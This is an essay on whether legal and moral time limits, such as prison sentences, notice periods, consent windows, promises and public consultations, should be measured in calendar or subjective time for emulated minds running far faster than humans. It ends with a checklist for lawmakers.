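In io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, George Dvorsky proposes that emulations should have a right not to be shut down against their will. Respecting this right in an emergency is difficult, because a one-minute conversation with a human doctor would put the emulation through 17 subjective hours of pain. The doctor could slow the emulation to human speed before asking what it wants, or the emulation could leave instructions in advance.

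### Serving a sentence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask how to measure an upload's four-year prison sentence. At *k* = 1,000, a sentence of four calendar years would last 4,000 subjective years, while one of four subjective years would end after about a day and a half of calendar time. The philosopher Rebecca Roache says in *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, published in The Long and Short, that we should work out the aims of punishment before choosing technology to serve them. We should likewise work out those aims before choosing whether to measure a sentence in calendar or subjective time.

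One aim of punishment is to give offenders what they deserve. A digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience a four-year sentence as 4,000 years. Its punishment is a thousand times the human's if measured in subjective time, but equal to the human's if measured in clock time.

In *Enhanced punishment*, Roache considered using mental speed to make sentences harsher. She was writing about the mother and stepfather who murdered four-year-old Daniel Pelka and would each serve at least 30 years. An upload running a million times faster than a human could serve 1,000 subjective years in eight and a half hours, then spend several hundred more in rehabilitation before the day was over. This would be much cheaper than keeping a human prisoner alive for 1,000 years. Roache later added that she does not advocate these methods. She also doubted that philosophers would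 ever be sure enough that an upload is the same person as the prisoner. If the upload is only a copy, the sentence punishes a new person instead of the murderer.

One commenter objected that Britain could already make prison much worse with whips and starvation diets, but doesn't because it would be wrong. If the state doesn't try to match the victim's suffering with old methods, it has no reason to do so with new ones. Roache replied that some harsher sentences might still be humane. A sentence experienced as a thousand years in prison seems far from humane, even if it takes only a few hours.

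For ordinary prison sentences, the best argument for using subjective time is consistency. According to the Howard League's *Sentencing inflation a judicial critique* (2024), there is no objective measure of how long a sentence an offence deserves, and judges try to keep punishments on a consistent scale. That scale comes from sentences that humans served at *k* = 1. A four-year sentence takes four years of a human prisoner's life, so an emulation given the same sentence should serve four subjective years.

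Another aim of punishment is deterrence, which depends on what potential offenders expect to lose. A much longer sentence may add less deterrence than its length suggests. If an emulation discounts its own future by 1% per subjective year, 4,000 years in prison seem only about 25 times as bad as four. A sentence that is short in calendar time may also deter less. A human who spends four years in prison loses four years with family and friends, while an emulation that serves four subjective years would be back with its human friends in a day and a half. Bostrom and Shulman point out that punishing individuals may not deter groups of minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest that the law may have to punish the group or the minds' creators instead.

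A prison sentence meant to protect the public must be measured in the time experienced by the people at risk. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would serve four subjective years in 35 hours, so human victims would be protected for only that long. After its release, the emulation could plan and attempt 1,000 times as many crimes per calendar year as a human with the same habits.

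| Sentence for a mind at *k* = 1,000 | Subjective time in prison | Protection for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Four calendar years at full speed | 4,000 years | 4 years |
| Four subjective years at full speed | 4 years | 35 hours |
| Four calendar years at human speed | 4 years | 4 years |
| Four calendar years paused | none | 4 years |

Slowing the prisoner to human speed would make the sentence last four years in both subjective and calendar time. But if the prisoner's family and friends run at *k* = 1,000, they will have lived another 4,000 subjective years by the time of its release, which could be a harsher punishment than prison. A court could instead let it serve four subjective years at full speed, then live freely among other digital minds without access to human computer systems until four calendar years have passed. The restriction would still be long, but the court could review it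 as the offender changed.

### Notice, consent and promises

A notice period gives someone time to think and to make arrangements. Suppose a tenant needs *s* days of thinking, and other people need *d* calendar days to find and prepare a new home. The tenant then needs a notice period of

*s*/*k* + *d*

calendar days. With ten days of thinking and 20 of outside work, a human needs 30 days. An emulation at *k* = 1,000 does its thinking in 14 minutes but still needs 20 days if humans have to install its new hardware. Thirty subjective days would give it only 43 minutes.

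A long notice period can also trap the person giving notice. If an emulation has to give a human employer 30 calendar days' notice before leaving, it faces 82 more subjective years of work. The employer may need the month to find a replacement, but doesn't need the emulation to work at full speed for all of it. The contract could set the handover period in calendar time and cap the emulation's work in subjective time.

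Some notice periods protect people who aren't party to the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 calendar days in advance (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Fifteen days would be 41 subjective years for a committee at *k* = 1,000. But if the notice is meant to let humans read the evidence and respond, a faster committee doesn't justify shortening it.

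Consent requires giving the slower party enough time to decide. If a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human leaves an offer open for one subjective day, the human has 86 seconds to accept it. Consent can also go out of date. If the fast mind agrees to a week-long experiment, it will be 19 subjective years older by the end, so the researchers should ask it again at intervals based on its subjective time. When an experiment changes the mind itself, asking afterwards may not be enough, because the change could affect the answer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a saved earlier version of a mind inspect such changes and veto them.

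Some people would give emulations a right to run at a particular speed. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulated people need access to real-time interaction to enjoy human rights, because these rights usually depend on dealing with other people and institutions. Hanson objects in *Random Rights Are Bad* that such rights take away options. If an emulation could afford to live only at a thousandth of human speed, a rule requiring human speed would make its life cost about 1,000 times as much, and it might never exist.

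A commenter replied that ems could waive the right. This would help an em that wants a slow, cheap life, but an employer might make the waiver a condition of creating it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not always enough protection, because someone could engineer the consent, or an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until its copies became a huge exploited class. A better rule might let minds choose to run slowly but guarantee them a way to return to human speed.

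Promises raise a similar problem. If a mind at *k* = 1,000 promises a human to keep a secret for ten years, the human will reasonably expect ten calendar years, which is 10,000 subjective years for the mind. Few people could sensibly promise anything for that long. The two could agree on a shorter calendar period or let the mind ask to be released after, say, 50 subjective years. They should also agree on what happens if the mind copies itself, since Sandberg notes that contract law doesn't settle whether both copies would be bound.

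### A century of thought in five weeks

At *k* = 1,000, a mind can think about a question for a century in 36.5 calendar days. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a milder acceleration, in which AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The shorter deadlines matter because people wouldn't speed up along with events. If they did, only the dates would change. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought the administration would have taken a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

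MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technological change continuing at its historical pace while people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If the world moved 1,000 times as fast, the equivalent would be one waking minute a day.

The forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends on total research effort, which can grow through more or smarter AI systems as well as faster ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, because discoveries get harder and researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Faster serial thought would reduce the duplication. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. Effort grows ten-million-fold even in their conservative scenario, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

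Fast minds can speed up argument, mathematical proof and simulation, but not slow experiments such as drug trials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that overall progress depends on the average field, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones in medicine. Researchers could also reuse old data and put an enormous amount of thought into designing each experiment. This is a good argument about progress in general, but a government that needs a particular trial to decide whether a drug is safe still has to wait for the results.

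Votes can't be sped up in the same way either. A fast assembly might predict, perhaps accurately, how humans would vote on a new constitution, but the prediction wouldn't give anyone a chance to object or to persuade a neighbour. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help people decide faster, though human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how fast.

A century of thought by one mind is also a poor substitute for a century of public debate. During those 36.5 days, eight billion humans live through a combined 800 million years, in many different circumstances. The fast mind can follow an argument much further than any of them, but it may spend the whole century relying on a mistaken assumption that another person would have questioned.

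Waiting for humans can also do harm. If a law permits cruelty to minds running at *k* = 1,000, a one-year public consultation prolongs that cruelty by 1,000 subjective years. A government could impose a temporary ban within days and decide on a permanent law after the consultation. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's desire to reverse them.

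It also makes sense to start the slow steps first. While the public consultation runs, fast minds have centuries of subjective time to examine the arguments and simulate the effects of each proposal. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some work, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, has to begin before AI progress accelerates, because it may be impossible afterwards.

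Some rules should stay fixed for many calendar years, even if fast minds would like to revise them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep their historical frequency but happen on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. With one upheaval every 50 subjective years at *k* = 1,000, one would occur every 18 days, or about 1,600 in an 80-year human life. Humans could be secure only if their basic protections lasted through thousands of subjective years of politics among fast minds.

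### A checklist for choosing a clock

Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn that everyday moral rules often depend on facts about humans that may not hold for digital minds. Rules that state a length of time usually assume that everyone lives at the same speed. Before applying one to minds at different speeds, a lawmaker can ask:

1. What is the rule for? If it has several purposes, they may need separate time limits.
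2. Does it limit what someone goes through, such as pain or imprisonment? Use that person's subjective time.
3. Does it protect other people? Use the time of the people it protects.
4. Does it give someone time to think or respond? Allow enough for the slowest person whose answer matters, and add calendar time for any outside work.
5. Could someone get around it by speeding up, slowing down, pausing or copying a mind? State in advance what happens then, and set limits on both clocks if necessary.
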